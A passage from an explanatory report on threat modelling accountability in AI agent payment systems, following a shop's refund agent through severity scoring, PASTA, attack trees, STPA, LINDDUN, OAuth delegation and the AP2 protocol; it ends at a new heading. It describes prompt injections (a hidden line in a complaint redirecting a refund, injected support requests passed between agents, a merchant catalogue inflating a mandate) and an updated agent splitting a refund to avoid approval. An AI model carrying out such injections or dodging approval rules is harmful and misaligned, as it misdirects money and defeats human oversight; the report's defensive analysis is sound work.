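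Such rankings are fragile. Two of the published ratings use values that aren't on their scales. One threat has "severe" difficulty of detection and another has "very high" likelihood, and the ranking above counts both as "high". Likelihood ratings are especially doubtful for accountability threats, because people estimate likelihood partly from past incidents, and incidents that leave no trace don't get counted.

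### A worked severity score

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) project aims to make such ratings more systematic. It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, and adds factors that make agents riskier, such as autonomy, access to tools and opacity. It also treats missing traces as something to score, under a core risk called "Agent Untraceability".

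The CVSS part causes trouble for accountability. Version 3.1 has the simplest arithmetic. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, it adds two quantities and rounds up to one decimal place:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges needed × user involvement
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If the impact is 0, the whole score is 0.

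The first threat to score is the hidden line in the complaint. The attacker works over the network (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), he needs no account at the shop (0.85), and Dana has to request the refund before the agent reads the complaint (0.62). Exploitability is therefore 2.84. If the analyst counts the redirected payment only as a high loss of integrity, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, a medium score.

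CVSS measures impact only on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A log without an approval field exposes no data, changes no data and takes no service offline, so all three impacts are 0, and so is the score. STRIDE pairs repudiation with a separate property, non-repudiation, which CVSS does not measure.

An early draft of AIVSS averaged the CVSS score with the agent's risk-factor total, which could be as high as 10, and then adjusted the result for circumstances. Suppose the shop's agent has a total of 6 and the analyst makes no adjustment.

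| Weakness | CVSS | Agent factors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction redirects a refund | 6.5 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Log has no field for approvals | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The second weakness gets its 3 entirely from the agent's general characteristics. If the shop adds the field, the agent will have the same autonomy and tools, so the score will barely change. This makes the score little use for deciding whether to add the field.

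The analyst could get a higher score by describing an attack that exploits the gap. For example, an employee might push through refunds to his friends because he knows nobody can check for approvals. That would involve a loss of integrity. But the rating would then depend on whether the analyst had thought of a dishonest employee, and the gap would be just as damaging in a dispute where everyone acted in good faith.

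*Beyond the Mandate*, the security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, uses AIVSS more carefully. It scores 48 threats separately for each type of system they apply to, and eight reach the "High" band in at least one. It also reports a study with eight raters that tested whether independent experts would arrive at the same bands. Separate scores make sense for accountability as well, because an unrecorded handover can't occur in a system with one agent but may be the central weakness in a system with five.

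### Six thousand refunds without proof

Even a well-chosen severity score describes a flaw at one moment, so it doesn't show how the number of actions without evidence grows over time. Suppose the shop makes 50 refunds a day that need approval, and customers or banks can dispute each one for 120 days. At any time, 50 × 120 = 6,000 refunds are open to dispute, and the shop can't prove that a supervisor approved any of them. It may lose nothing for years, until a bank or a tax inspector asks for proof of approval.

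Fixing the log also takes longer to have its full effect than blocking hidden instructions, which makes the next refund safe. If the shop adds the approval field today, the next refund will have evidence, but the 6,000 earlier ones still won't. That number falls by 50 a day and reaches zero only after 120 days. A team that waits for the first dispute before adding the field will have no evidence for that dispute or for many of the later ones. This is a good reason to fix the log before launch, even if it scores lower than almost everything else on the list.

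One alternative is to make evidence a condition of launch instead of ranking it against other threats. *Beyond the Mandate* lists eight security requirements for the payment protocol, one of which is that the signed authorisations, checkout records and receipts needed for disputes remain available, attributable and protected against tampering. It also treats the period after the payment as a phase of the transaction with its own security needs.

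Dana's shop could similarly require that, for every refund in the last 120 days, it can show the original request, the approval and which card received the money. A tester could then pick ten refunds at random and ask for all three. The shop would fail this test with its present log.

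## Methods that start from business risk, attack paths or privacy

The shop's missing approval field scored 0 for severity because it matched none of the harms in the scoring system. PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) has no fixed list of harms. The analyst writes down what the organisation needs from the system, then rates each threat by how much it would damage those objectives. Lost proof can therefore count as a serious harm if the analyst has listed proof as an objective.

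### A duty stated in the first stage

PASTA has seven stages. The right-hand column follows a shop that has stated a duty to prove who authorised each refund.

| Stage | Refund example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the business objectives | For 120 days, the shop can show a customer's bank who requested and who approved any refund |
| 2. Define the technical scope | The approval screen and the payment company's records come into scope, along with the agents |
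| 3. Break the system into parts | The analyst marks where Dana's name and the approval travel, and where they stop |
| 4. Analyse the threats | An employee could push through refunds to friends because nobody can check for approvals |
| 5. Look for weaknesses | The log has no approval field, and an administrator can edit it |
| 6. Model the attacks | The analyst follows one such refund from the request to the log entry |
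| 7. Analyse risk and impact | 6,000 refunds are open to dispute without proof of approval |

The last row makes the missing field look more important than its severity score did. At an average of 80 euros each, the refunds in that row total 480,000 euros. The shop would probably lose only a small part of that, but a manager can compare the figure with the cost of adding the field.

According to Joshi and colleagues, PASTA's advantage over STRIDE is that it combines business and technical objectives. They also note that it involves an organisation's key decision-makers. That helps here because the programmer who designs the log may not know what banks ask for in their letters, but the person who answers them does.

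Suppose instead that the first stage lists only fast refunds and low losses from fraud. The analyst still finds the hidden line in the complaint, which threatens the second objective. She may also notice in stage five that the log has no approval field. But the later stages take the objectives as given, and the missing field damages neither of them, so in stage seven she has no reason to rank it above anything else.

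A vague objective such as "keep an audit trail" is little better, since the shop's original log, with one line per refund, would satisfy it. The objective in the table is more useful because it specifies whom the shop must convince, of what, and for how long.

Even with a good objective, an analyst in the middle stages of PASTA thinks mostly about attackers and could easily miss the mix-up between the two orders.

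### A tree for an action no one can be held to

Analysts often model attacks as trees. They put the attacker's goal at the top and split it into the steps that lead there, joined by AND where the attacker needs every step and by OR where any one is enough. Jawad and colleagues draw such trees after a STRIDE analysis to show how an attacker could carry out an identified threat.

The goal can also be a failure of evidence. The tree below has one branch for each of the five questions that Nian and colleagues ask of a record.

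- **Goal: a refund that no one can be held to** (OR)
  - Nobody can show what happened, because the log omits the card.
  - Nobody can show the context, because the log omits the blocked attempt and the approval.
  - Nobody can say whether it was allowed, because the shop never wrote down what the agent may refund.
  - Nobody can trace it to a person (AND)
    - The payment runs under the account support-agent-2.
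    - The instruction to the sub-agent leaves out Dana and her request.
  - An outsider has no reason to believe the record (AND)
    - An administrator can edit the log.
    - No copy exists outside the shop.

The OR at the top has an unwelcome consequence. If each branch affects one refund in ten, independently of the others, the share of refunds with at least one gap is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Repairing one branch completely only brings it down to 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. (In practice the branches are not independent, since a failed logging service would open several at once.)

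Attacks often have the opposite structure, in which several conditions must all hold. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) describes a malicious tool that steals a developer's credentials. For the theft to succeed, the developer must install the tool, hidden instructions must reach the agent, the tool must have access to the credentials, and the agent must be able to send data out. Blocking any one of these stops the theft, whereas the shop has to close all five of its branches.

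Schneider, a security consultant, builds such trees from scenarios. His method has eight steps in three phases:

- In discovery, the team sorts the system into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents), lists the ways into each zone, and walks realistic attacks through them.
- In formalisation, it turns the worst attacks into trees, labels each step with a risk from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and derives controls.
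- In validation, it asks what would happen if each control failed. It also checks whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Tracing a whole attack path reveals failures that an element-by-element review can miss. In one of Schneider's scenarios, a customer hides instructions in a support request. A triage agent passes them on, a knowledge agent adds genuine information, and a transaction agent changes an account because the request came from trusted peers. The supervisor agent logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the protocol. Schneider writes that detecting the attack requires comparing the sequence of actions with what the user originally wanted. That comparison is possible only if the system has kept the user's request, so a team working through the scenario learns that the log must include it.

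Schneider then matches the controls to AIUC-1, a standard that outside auditors use to certify AI agents. The July 2026 release requires a log of every tool call and its parameters by default, but a record of delegations between agents is optional. The shop's agent could therefore be certified even if its log included the refund's values but omitted Dana. For this kind of reason, Schneider warns against starting from the standard and uses the tree to justify controls that an audit would not require.

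Schneider's way of choosing goals works less well for accountability. Each goal starts as an "evil user story", in which a named persona wants something harmful for a stated purpose. If nobody can attach a persona to a story, Schneider considers it "usually not a threat, just a worry". This rule keeps a workshop from spending time on vague fears, but it also excludes accidents such as the mix-up between the two orders and the developer who forgot the approval field.

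A team can partly address this by using a persona who disputes the action: "As a customer who received a refund, I want to claim that it never arrived, so that the shop pays twice." The shop needs the card details and the payment company's receipt to answer that claim, and the same evidence would settle an honest dispute. But the story still gives the team no reason to ask how the planning agent picks an order.

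### Unsafe actions without an attacker

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not depend on an attacker. The analyst defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Dana directs the agent, which directs the sub-agent, which directs the payment company, and a supervisor can allow or block a payment. Feedback travels in the opposite direction.

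The analyst then considers how each control action could become unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the possibilities: the action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early. At the handover, the agent might wrongly name order 4471, send the instruction before the supervisor has approved it, or leave the sub-agent able to make payments after the job is done.

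Last, she works out how each unsafe action could come about. One cause of refunding the wrong order is the unranked list of complaints. Another is that Dana's screen showed "refund completed" without an order number, so she did not catch the error. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop is working properly. STPA leads an analyst to the handover and to Dana's missing feedback, neither of which STRIDE's table marks for repudiation.

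Feedback that solves the safety problem may not leave evidence, however. The analyst could solve it by showing the order number on Dana's screen, but once Dana closed the window, nobody could prove what she had seen. STPA covers this only if the analyst lists "the shop cannot establish who authorised a payment" among the losses in the first step, a weakness it shares with PASTA.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) did turn up cases of missing evidence when it applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards include a call to the model that the tool never logs, and two outputs silently attributed to different model versions. Both could happen at Dana's shop without an intruder, for instance if a vendor replaced the model behind support-agent-2 overnight. The paper claims that classical STPA, meaning STPA applied to an aircraft or an infusion pump,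 never raises these hazards. This does not show that STRIDE would have missed them.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI more broadly. It derives the constraint that safeguards must always match the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy, and that the system must detect and respond to any mismatch. Suppose an updated agent starts splitting an 86-euro refund into two payments of 43 euros to pay the customer sooner. Neither payment needs approval, so the shop's rule no longer stops the agent from refunding the full amount without approval, even though nobody attacked the system.

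Some evidence suggests that thinking about whole systems helps analysts, though it comes from students using STRIDE. Joshi and colleagues compared software engineering classes at Purdue University. Students who had learned only STRIDE concentrated on threats to single components, while a later class that also had a lecture on systems thinking found threats between components as well. The later class also had a new modelling tool and an assignment that required fuller reasons, so the lecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

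STPA is laborious. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At that rate, six control actions in the refund system would produce 24 unsafe control actions and 96 loss scenarios.

### When proof is the threat

PASTA, attack trees and STPA can all treat missing evidence as a fault. In LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats, the evidence itself can be the fault. Its name comes from seven types of threat:

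- **Linking:** someone connects pieces of data to learn more about a person.
- **Identifying:** someone learns who the person is.
- **Non-repudiation:** someone can attribute a claim or an action to the person.
- **Detecting:** someone deduces from observation that the person was involved.
- **Data disclosure:** an organisation collects, stores, uses or shares too much personal data.
- **Unawareness and unintervenability:** people don't know what happens to their data or can't influence it.
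- **Non-compliance:** an organisation departs from laws, standards or good practice.

In LINDDUN, the analyst usually starts from a data-flow diagram, as in STRIDE, and uses a tree for each threat type to find specific causes. The third type, non-repudiation, is the property that STRIDE tries to protect. Wuyts (2023), who helped develop LINDDUN, divides it into evidence of the action and attribution of the action to the individual. If either is missing, the person can deny the action.

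In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) analysed a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their own employment data, and found 127 privacy threats. One came from logs that keep voice recordings, transcriptions and session identifiers. These logs meant employees could no longer plausibly deny having made sensitive requests, which could harm their reputations or careers. If an employee asked how much notice she must give before resigning and then decided to stay, a manager with access to the log could prove that she had thought about leaving.

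They also describe the reverse case, in which the chatbot tells an employee that her holiday is approved and later denies having said so. They classify this as interference with personal decision making, a threat type they added for generative AI. Her best evidence would be the log that endangers the first employee.

They then tried the extended framework on a multi-agent assistant that books travel, orders food and writes messages. They identified 98 threats, only 9 of which depended on the new additions, and found no need for further additions. Liao and colleagues left the structure of the non-repudiation category unchanged because they judged that it already described the threats they found. Industry practitioners reviewed the results, but the framework's developers carried out the trial themselves.

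Their judgement covers only privacy threats. An analyst who used LINDDUN alone could list Dana's name in the log as a non-repudiation threat and recommend removing it, while another analyst using STRIDE on the same diagram would recommend putting it back.

### Which part needs proof

In *Privacy, Glitter and Unicorns*, Wuyts (2020) argues that the two requirements need not conflict, because they apply to different parts of a system. In an online election, officials may need to prove that someone voted, but nobody should be able to prove who that person voted for.

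Part of the refund log can be divided just as cleanly. The shop has to prove that it paid 86 euros to a certain card and that a supervisor approved the payment. Dana made the request as part of her job, so she has little need to deny it to her employer. NIST reaches a similar judgement in a worked LINDDUN analysis of a process for handling identifiable samples. The only thing a person who gave a sample could deny is having given it, and the people who know that have to know it anyway. The customer may have more reason to want deniability, since her complaint may mention that the lamp was for her hospital room.

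The division doesn't work when somebody needs to know why an agent acted, because the private content is often also the cause of the action. An election official can confirm that a person voted without seeing the ballot, but an investigator of the hijacked refund needs the text of the complaint, because the hidden line in it caused the payment.

| Content of the log | Use to an auditor | Privacy threat |
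|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Show what Dana asked for | Staff cannot deny a sensitive request |
| Retrieved documents | Show what the agent relied on, including any hidden instruction | They reveal details about the customer, and about other people in the search results |
| Reasoning | May show why the agent chose order 4417 | It may contain guesses about the customer, some of them false |

False guesses in the agent's reasoning create another problem. Suppose it describes the customer as a repeat claimant when this was her first complaint. She has good reason to want that corrected, but if the shop overwrites the sentence, it loses the evidence of what the agent relied on. The shop could keep the original and attach a correction, but it would then store a false statement about her for longer.

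Removing all this content would still leave some threats. Liao and colleagues point out that agent logs and patterns of file access can reveal what a user did. For example, someone who sees a log entry showing that the HR chatbot opened the resignation policy at 23:10 could infer that a user was considering resigning, even if the log contains none of the conversation.

The analyst also has to anticipate the contents before the system runs. *PriMod4AI* (2026) criticises LINDDUN as mainly a design-time method that does not address risks that emerge during training, use or deployment. The diagram of Dana's system has an arrow labelled "complaint" but does not show that one customer in fifty will mention an illness.

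### Keeping less and proving less

LINDDUN helps an analyst find these threats but gives less help in choosing a remedy. Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Right Tool for the Job* that researchers know plenty about privacy threats and remedies but lack a detailed way to get from one to the other. They cite a count of reusable privacy designs in which 59 concern processes, such as informing users, and only 19 concern the data itself. They also cite a case study of a robotaxi service in which researchers had to propose new designs for deleting data and for replacing sensitive data. A shop with an agent log would want to do both.

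The simplest remedy is data minimisation, which means keeping less data. Bellemans and colleagues list four tactics for it: select, exclude, strip and destroy. The shop could log the complaint's number instead of its text, and keep only the refund's order, amount, card and approval. An auditor could still check the structural rules, but could not explain the hijacked refund if someone had since edited or deleted the complaint.

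Stripping hidden data can be especially damaging. One established design removes invisible metadata from files before an organisation stores or shares them. If the shop cleaned its complaints in a similar way before logging them, it might delete the white text on the white background, which is the only evidence of the attack. The shop can't keep only the suspicious complaints either, because it doesn't yet know which ones they are.

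Redaction preserves more evidence if the shop replaces the card number with a commitment, a value computed from the number and a random secret that fixes the number without revealing it. If the bank later supplies the card number and the shop supplies the secret, an auditor can confirm that they match the entry. The auditor depends on the shop to keep the secret and on someone else to hold the original. This works for card numbers, but if the shop deletes its only copy of a complaint, nobody can reproduce the text word for word, and the commitment can't be used to find out what the complaint contained.

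The shop could also encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the entries are due for deletion. This leaves the sequence of entries intact, so an auditor can still see that an entry exists and that nobody has altered it, but can't read it. The method causes trouble when an entry concerns two customers, as with the search results that led to the mix-up, which contain complaints about orders 4417 and 4471. If one customer's key protects that entry, destroying the key on her behalf also removes the evidence for the other customer's dispute.

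Destroying keys also gives a dishonest operator a legitimate-looking way to get rid of evidence just before an audit. The shop would need to record who destroyed each key and when, and to suspend destruction for any refund in dispute. Suspending destruction means some customers will wait longer for their data to be erased.

Limiting access keeps the evidence complete but lets fewer people see it. The shop might require two managers to agree before anyone opens a complaint in the log, and let an outside auditor open only the entries for disputed refunds. This would keep a curious manager from reading about the employee who asked about resigning, but it would also keep the auditor from noticing patterns across undisputed refunds, such as a run of payments to one employee's friends.

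The shop may need to keep some records for longer than the 120-day dispute period. If a message poisoned the agent's memory 60 days before the refund, the shop needs that message for 60 + 120 = 180 days. A longer delay between the poisoning and the refund would require longer retention. That delay has no natural upper limit, and the law may set its own minimum or maximum retention period. One compromise is to keep the times, amounts, cards and approvals for years and delete the complaints, prompts and reasoning after 180 days. After the deletion, the shop could still prove that a supervisor approved the refund, but could no longer show why the agent chose that order.

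## Proving who authorised an agent's action

Even if the shop kept its refund entries for ten years, they would still name only support-agent-2. The usual remedy is to give every agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to issue each agent its own keys or certificates, and to deny access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires exactly one identifier per agent. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

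### Four ways for an agent to log in

The shop could give its agents access to the payment system in four ways. The table applies if the record of the refund is complete and unaltered.

| Arrangement | What an investigator can prove | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Dana's login | Someone or something used Dana's account | Whether Dana or the agent acted |
| Several agents share a service account | Something with access to the account acted | Which agent, and for whom |
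| The agent has its own identity | This agent acted | For whom, and within what limits |
| The agent has its own identity and a signed delegation | This agent acted under authority from Dana's account, within stated limits | Whether Dana wanted this refund |

Letting the agent use Dana's login produces the most misleading record, because an entry with a person's name looks like better evidence than one with a machine's. The entry is the same whether Dana refunds a friend and blames the agent or the agent makes a mistake and the shop blames Dana.

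When an agent uses a shared account, its actions at least aren't wrongly recorded as a particular user's. But such accounts often rely on a fixed API key, which Kasselman and colleagues call an antipattern because anyone who holds the key can use it and it doesn't identify who did.

With separate identities, the investigator can tell the sub-agent's actions from the agent's. But if twelve employees use the same agent, she still has to work out which of them made the request. She could match the time of the refund to the chat history, unless two employees asked for refunds in the same minute.

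The identity also belongs to the program, not the model it calls. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, a running program that calls a model, and they forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials. This is sensible, since a hidden instruction then can't make the model reveal them. But if a vendor replaced the model, refunds issued before and after would carry the same identifier.

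Only the fourth arrangement records Dana's role. When an agent acts for a user, Kasselman and colleagues expect the user to delegate authority to the agent, and they expect the system to preserve the user's context and record it in audit trails.

### Dana's authority, token by token

OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user without knowing her password. An authorisation server issues tokens, which in this example are short signed statements, and the program presents one with each request. In a token exchange, a program hands in one token and receives another for the next step, and the refund would need three tokens in all.

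| Token | Subject | Actor | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's | Dana | None | Customer support | 11:40 |
| The agent's | Dana | Agent | Refunds up to 200 euros | 10:50 |
| The sub-agent's | Dana | Sub-agent, with the agent as earlier actor | Refund 86 euros on order 4417 | 10:45 |

1. Dana logs in at 10:40 and receives a token that names her as the subject.
2. The agent sends the server Dana's token and its own credential. The server checks both and issues a second token, in which Dana is still the subject and the agent is the actor, the party using her authority.
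3. The sub-agent sends the server the second token and its own credential. It receives a third token, which covers a single refund and expires within minutes.
4. The sub-agent presents the third token at 10:42 and makes the payment.

If the shop stores the third token with the log entry, an investigator can trace the refund from the sub-agent to the agent to Dana. The expiry also helps settle some disputes, because a refund at 10:46 would be outside the delegated authority regardless of what anyone claimed later.

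Dana never mentioned order 4417. The agent inferred the number from the complaint and requested a token for that order. If the agent had confused 4417 with 4471, the server would have issued an equally valid token for 4471, with Dana as the subject. A narrow scope limits what a hijacked sub-agent can do, but it also records the agent's interpretation in a signed token alongside Dana's name. An investigator who mistook the scope for Dana's instruction would blame Dana for the agent's mistake.

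### Where the chain breaks

The chain can break at the first exchange, because the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, allows a server to issue a token that names Dana but no actor. The agent then appears to be Dana, which leaves the shop in the situation shown in the first row of the table of logins.

The chain of delegation can also be lost when an agent hands work to a sub-agent. A developer may find it easier to let the agent pass on its own token, and the log will then attribute everything the sub-agent does to the agent. If the agent creates a sub-agent while running and nobody has registered an identity for it, the sub-agent has no credential to exchange. Even a correct token for the sub-agent may not preserve the chain in the receiving system's log. RFC 8693 requires that system to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information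 only. If a developer logs only the fields used in the decision, the log will omit the agent that called the sub-agent.

The link to Dana is most likely to break at the payment company. If the company accepts only an API key that it issued to the shop, the shop's code has to send that key instead of the third token. The payment company's record then contains the shop's name, and the shop's record contains Dana's. Only the time, the amount and the order number connect the two records. The shop could partly fix this by sending a reference number for the token and asking the payment company to repeat it on the receipt. Kasselman and colleagues permit a second credential for systems that can't use the agent's main one, but they exclude communication within and between tools from their draft. If the payment company passed the refund to another processor, the draft would have no rule for passing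 on Dana's name.

Tokens can expire while an action waits for approval. If the supervisor takes two hours to approve the refund, all three tokens will have expired. The shop could issue tokens that last all day, but a thief would also have all day to use them. It could let the agent continue on its own authority, but the record would no longer include Dana. Asking Dana to log in again is slower but preserves the chain of authorisation.

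### Standards still in draft

None of the IETF drafts on agents described here is a finished standard. The one by Kasselman and colleagues is the furthest along. An IETF working group on workload identity adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 a successor under the group's name had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change.

Other drafts address particular links in the chain. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have a field for the actor but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. The shop and the payment company could therefore both follow the specifications and still record the sub-agent differently. The IETF's expired draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* would have identified the specific agent in the authorisation request and authenticated the agent before issuing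 a token. Another IETF draft, the Agent Authorization Profile, adds fields for the agent's task, its delegation chain and the human oversight it requires.

Proposals differ in how fully they cover evidence. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines proof of the user's consent with delegation across several agents, which is close to what Dana's shop needs. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) specifies tokens whose authority narrows at each exchange but leaves the interfaces for storing audit records to other specifications, so a shop could implement the draft in full and still discard every token after use.

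### Why mutual TLS is not proof

The six agencies' advice to use mutual transport layer security (mutual TLS) "to ensure non-repudiation" fails because of how the protocol protects messages once the connection is open:

1. The sub-agent and the payment company show each other certificates, and each signs data from the opening exchange with its private key. Each now knows who the other is.
2. They agree on a set of secret session keys, which both of them hold.
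3. The sender encrypts each message and adds a tag computed from the message and a session key. The receiver uses the same key to check the tag.

When the request for 86 euros arrives with a valid tag, the payment company can be sure the shop sent it, because only the two of them have the session key and the payment company knows it didn't write the message itself. The customer's bank can't tell which of them wrote a record, because either could change 86 to 860 in its saved copy, compute a new tag with the key, and present a record that checks out as well as the original. The signatures from step 1 show at most that the two parties opened a connection.

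If the sub-agent signed the request itself with a private key that the payment company doesn't have, the signature would show what the sub-agent had requested. The payment company could not forge a signature on a request for 860 euros. Because the bank could check the signature as well as the payment company, it would meet NIST's definition of non-repudiation.

Kasselman and colleagues describe another weakness of mutual TLS. Proxies, gateways and load balancers often end one TLS connection and start another. If the shop's traffic passes through a gateway, the payment company authenticates the gateway and does not receive the sub-agent's certificate. Their draft therefore also covers signatures on individual web requests. Developers who use these need to make sure the signature covers the body of the request, because a signature on the address alone would not prove the amount.

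Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, which limit the damage from theft but can also make old signatures harder to verify. A customer can dispute a refund 119 days later, when the sub-agent's key may have been out of use for months, and the bank will want proof that the key was valid at 10:42 on the day of the refund. One threat listed in *Beyond the Mandate* is that a genuine signature can become impossible to verify if nobody preserves the certificates and trust settings from the time of signing.

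### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, puts signatures on the content of a purchase. Its signed documents are called mandates. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a Payment Mandate proves to the companies handling the money that she authorised the payment. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

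1. Her shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows her the mandates, obtains her consent and starts the signing.
4. A credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, and a processor settles the payment.
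5. The merchant and the payment side return receipts linked to the mandates.

Unlike Dana's log, the shared hash ties the user's payment approval to a specific cart. If someone attached the approval to a different cart, the hashes would no longer match and the check would fail.

Version 0.2, from April 2026, also covers purchases made while the user is away. Before leaving, the user approves "open" mandates that set limits, such as a maximum price, and contain the agent's public key. The agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a specific purchase. Anyone checking the purchase can trace the closed mandate back to the open one and compare the price with the limit. This is the fourth arrangement with the terms of the purchase included.

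AP2 accepts a mandate signed either with a key that the user holds or by a trusted company that provides the agent. In the second case, the signature proves only that the company reported the user's consent. If the user later denies having consented, the main evidence against her comes from a company with a stake in the outcome of the dispute.

### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

*Beyond the Mandate* analyses AP2 version 0.2. It assumes that the cryptography works and nobody can forge a mandate, so an attacker has to influence what goes into one. It divides a purchase into five phases and distinguishes five kinds of deployment, from a single shopping agent to marketplaces and shared tool servers. It uses MAESTRO to find threats. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated five attacks on it, which together cover the eight threats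 they rated high.

In one attack, a user asks her shopping agent for a camera costing no more than $50. The agent includes a sub-agent that compares each proposed mandate with her request, but a recent change to its prompt lets it accept differences that the context seems to justify. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent uses this information to create an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The screen describes the limit and the missing restriction as allowances for the checkout, the sub-agent raises no warning, and the user approves. The merchant charges $80.

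In a dispute, the merchant can produce a valid authorisation for that amount. The user can point to her original request, but the mandate does not include that request or the catalogue text and tool reply that changed it. AP2's evidence therefore favours the merchant unless somebody kept those records separately.

Two other attacks recreate the problem of a shared account. In the first, a competitor on a shared payments platform sets up a tool with a name similar to the real one's, collects live transaction numbers, and uses them to call functions reserved for the credential provider. In the second, a small merchant obtains the payment token of a rival's customer because the platform stores all its merchants' tokens together. In both cases the audit trail names only the platform, so a purchase can be signed at every official step without any record of who interfered with it.

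A fourth attack creates false evidence. In Google's reference implementation, the shopping agent supplies data about the risk of fraud in a field that nobody checks. A fraudster with a stolen card writes there that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, and the payment processor skips the check. An investigator who trusted the field would conclude that it had taken place. (The remaining attack uses a web address with one altered character to move the purchase to the older version of AP2, which has weaker protection against reuse of a mandate.)

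*Beyond the Mandate* classes seven of its 48 threats as accountability failures. In a marketplace, for example, the signatures may identify the marketplace but not the seller who set the price. A tool may display a prompt that looks like AP2's consent screen but leaves no consent record, and data protection duties may require the deletion of evidence needed in a dispute. Only the mixing of different merchants' data, which made the stolen token possible, was rated in the high band.

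The researchers also tested whether STRIDE would find the same threats. They ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each kind of deployment. They then had a second model compare the results with their catalogue.

| Family | Fully found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability failures | 2 | 1 | 4 of 7 |
| All other families | 17 | 12 | 12 of 41 |

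STRIDE-GPT missed 57% of the seven accountability threats and 29% of the rest. This fits the argument that STRIDE's repudiation category is a weak prompt for identifying threats involving agents, but the sample is small, and one run per deployment doesn't show how much the results vary. The researchers checked the matches by hand but not the misses. Two outside annotators judged whether the missed threats were valid and distinct, but not whether STRIDE-GPT had really missed them. The catalogue's makers also wrote the answer key, so STRIDE-GPT could outperform the catalogue only by finding a threat they had overlooked, and it found none.

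Eight raters scored the severity of 25 of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original. This shows that the scoring rules are clear, but not that they give accountability enough weight. *Beyond the Mandate* also includes a scanner that checks AP2 software for threats. The researchers tested it on 18 cases, none of them from the accountability family, so its ability to find missing evidence is unknown.

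### When the owner disowns the agent

Ramil and colleagues treat repudiation as an owner's "liability evasion" and want to make it impossible to disown an agent. Each agent derives a decentralised identifier from its own public key, so no central registrar has to issue one. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, stores this identifier with a hash of the agent's model. The owner signs a statement that the agent is hers and a separate delegation that sets out what it may do and for how long.

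In one example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. A program on the blockchain carries out a trade only if Alice owns the agent, she has delegated this kind of trade to it, the delegation has not expired, and she has not revoked it.

The last condition matters in disputes because an owner can claim that she withdrew her permission just before the loss. Large trades in the example must wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If Alice revokes her permission 5 blocks after the agent submits a trade, the revocation becomes final at block 25 and stops the trade. If she waits until block 50, the revocation becomes final at block 70, too late to stop it. The ledger fixes the order of these events, so neither Alice nor her trading partner can change it afterwards.

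The evidence about the model is weaker. The hash identifies the model that the owner registered, but nobody checks it against the model in use. Instead, the system monitors for changes in behaviour, such as slower responses. Ramil and colleagues accept that a substitute model could escape detection by staying within the normal range.

The paper also concedes that its framework provides attribution but not enforcement. The framework can't compel an owner to pay more than the collateral she has already locked up. The paper says the framework can prove who is liable even when the owner uses a pseudonym, but a pseudonym leads only to a key, and someone would still have to find the person who holds it.

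Calling a denial "evasion" also implies that the owner is avoiding a debt she knows is hers. If Dana owned the refund agent, she would be honest in denying that she authorised the hijacked refund, even though the ledger would show that she owned the agent, that she had delegated authority to it and that the refund was within its limits. A court or a contract might still make her pay, but that would only settle who bears the loss.

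### What the signer meant

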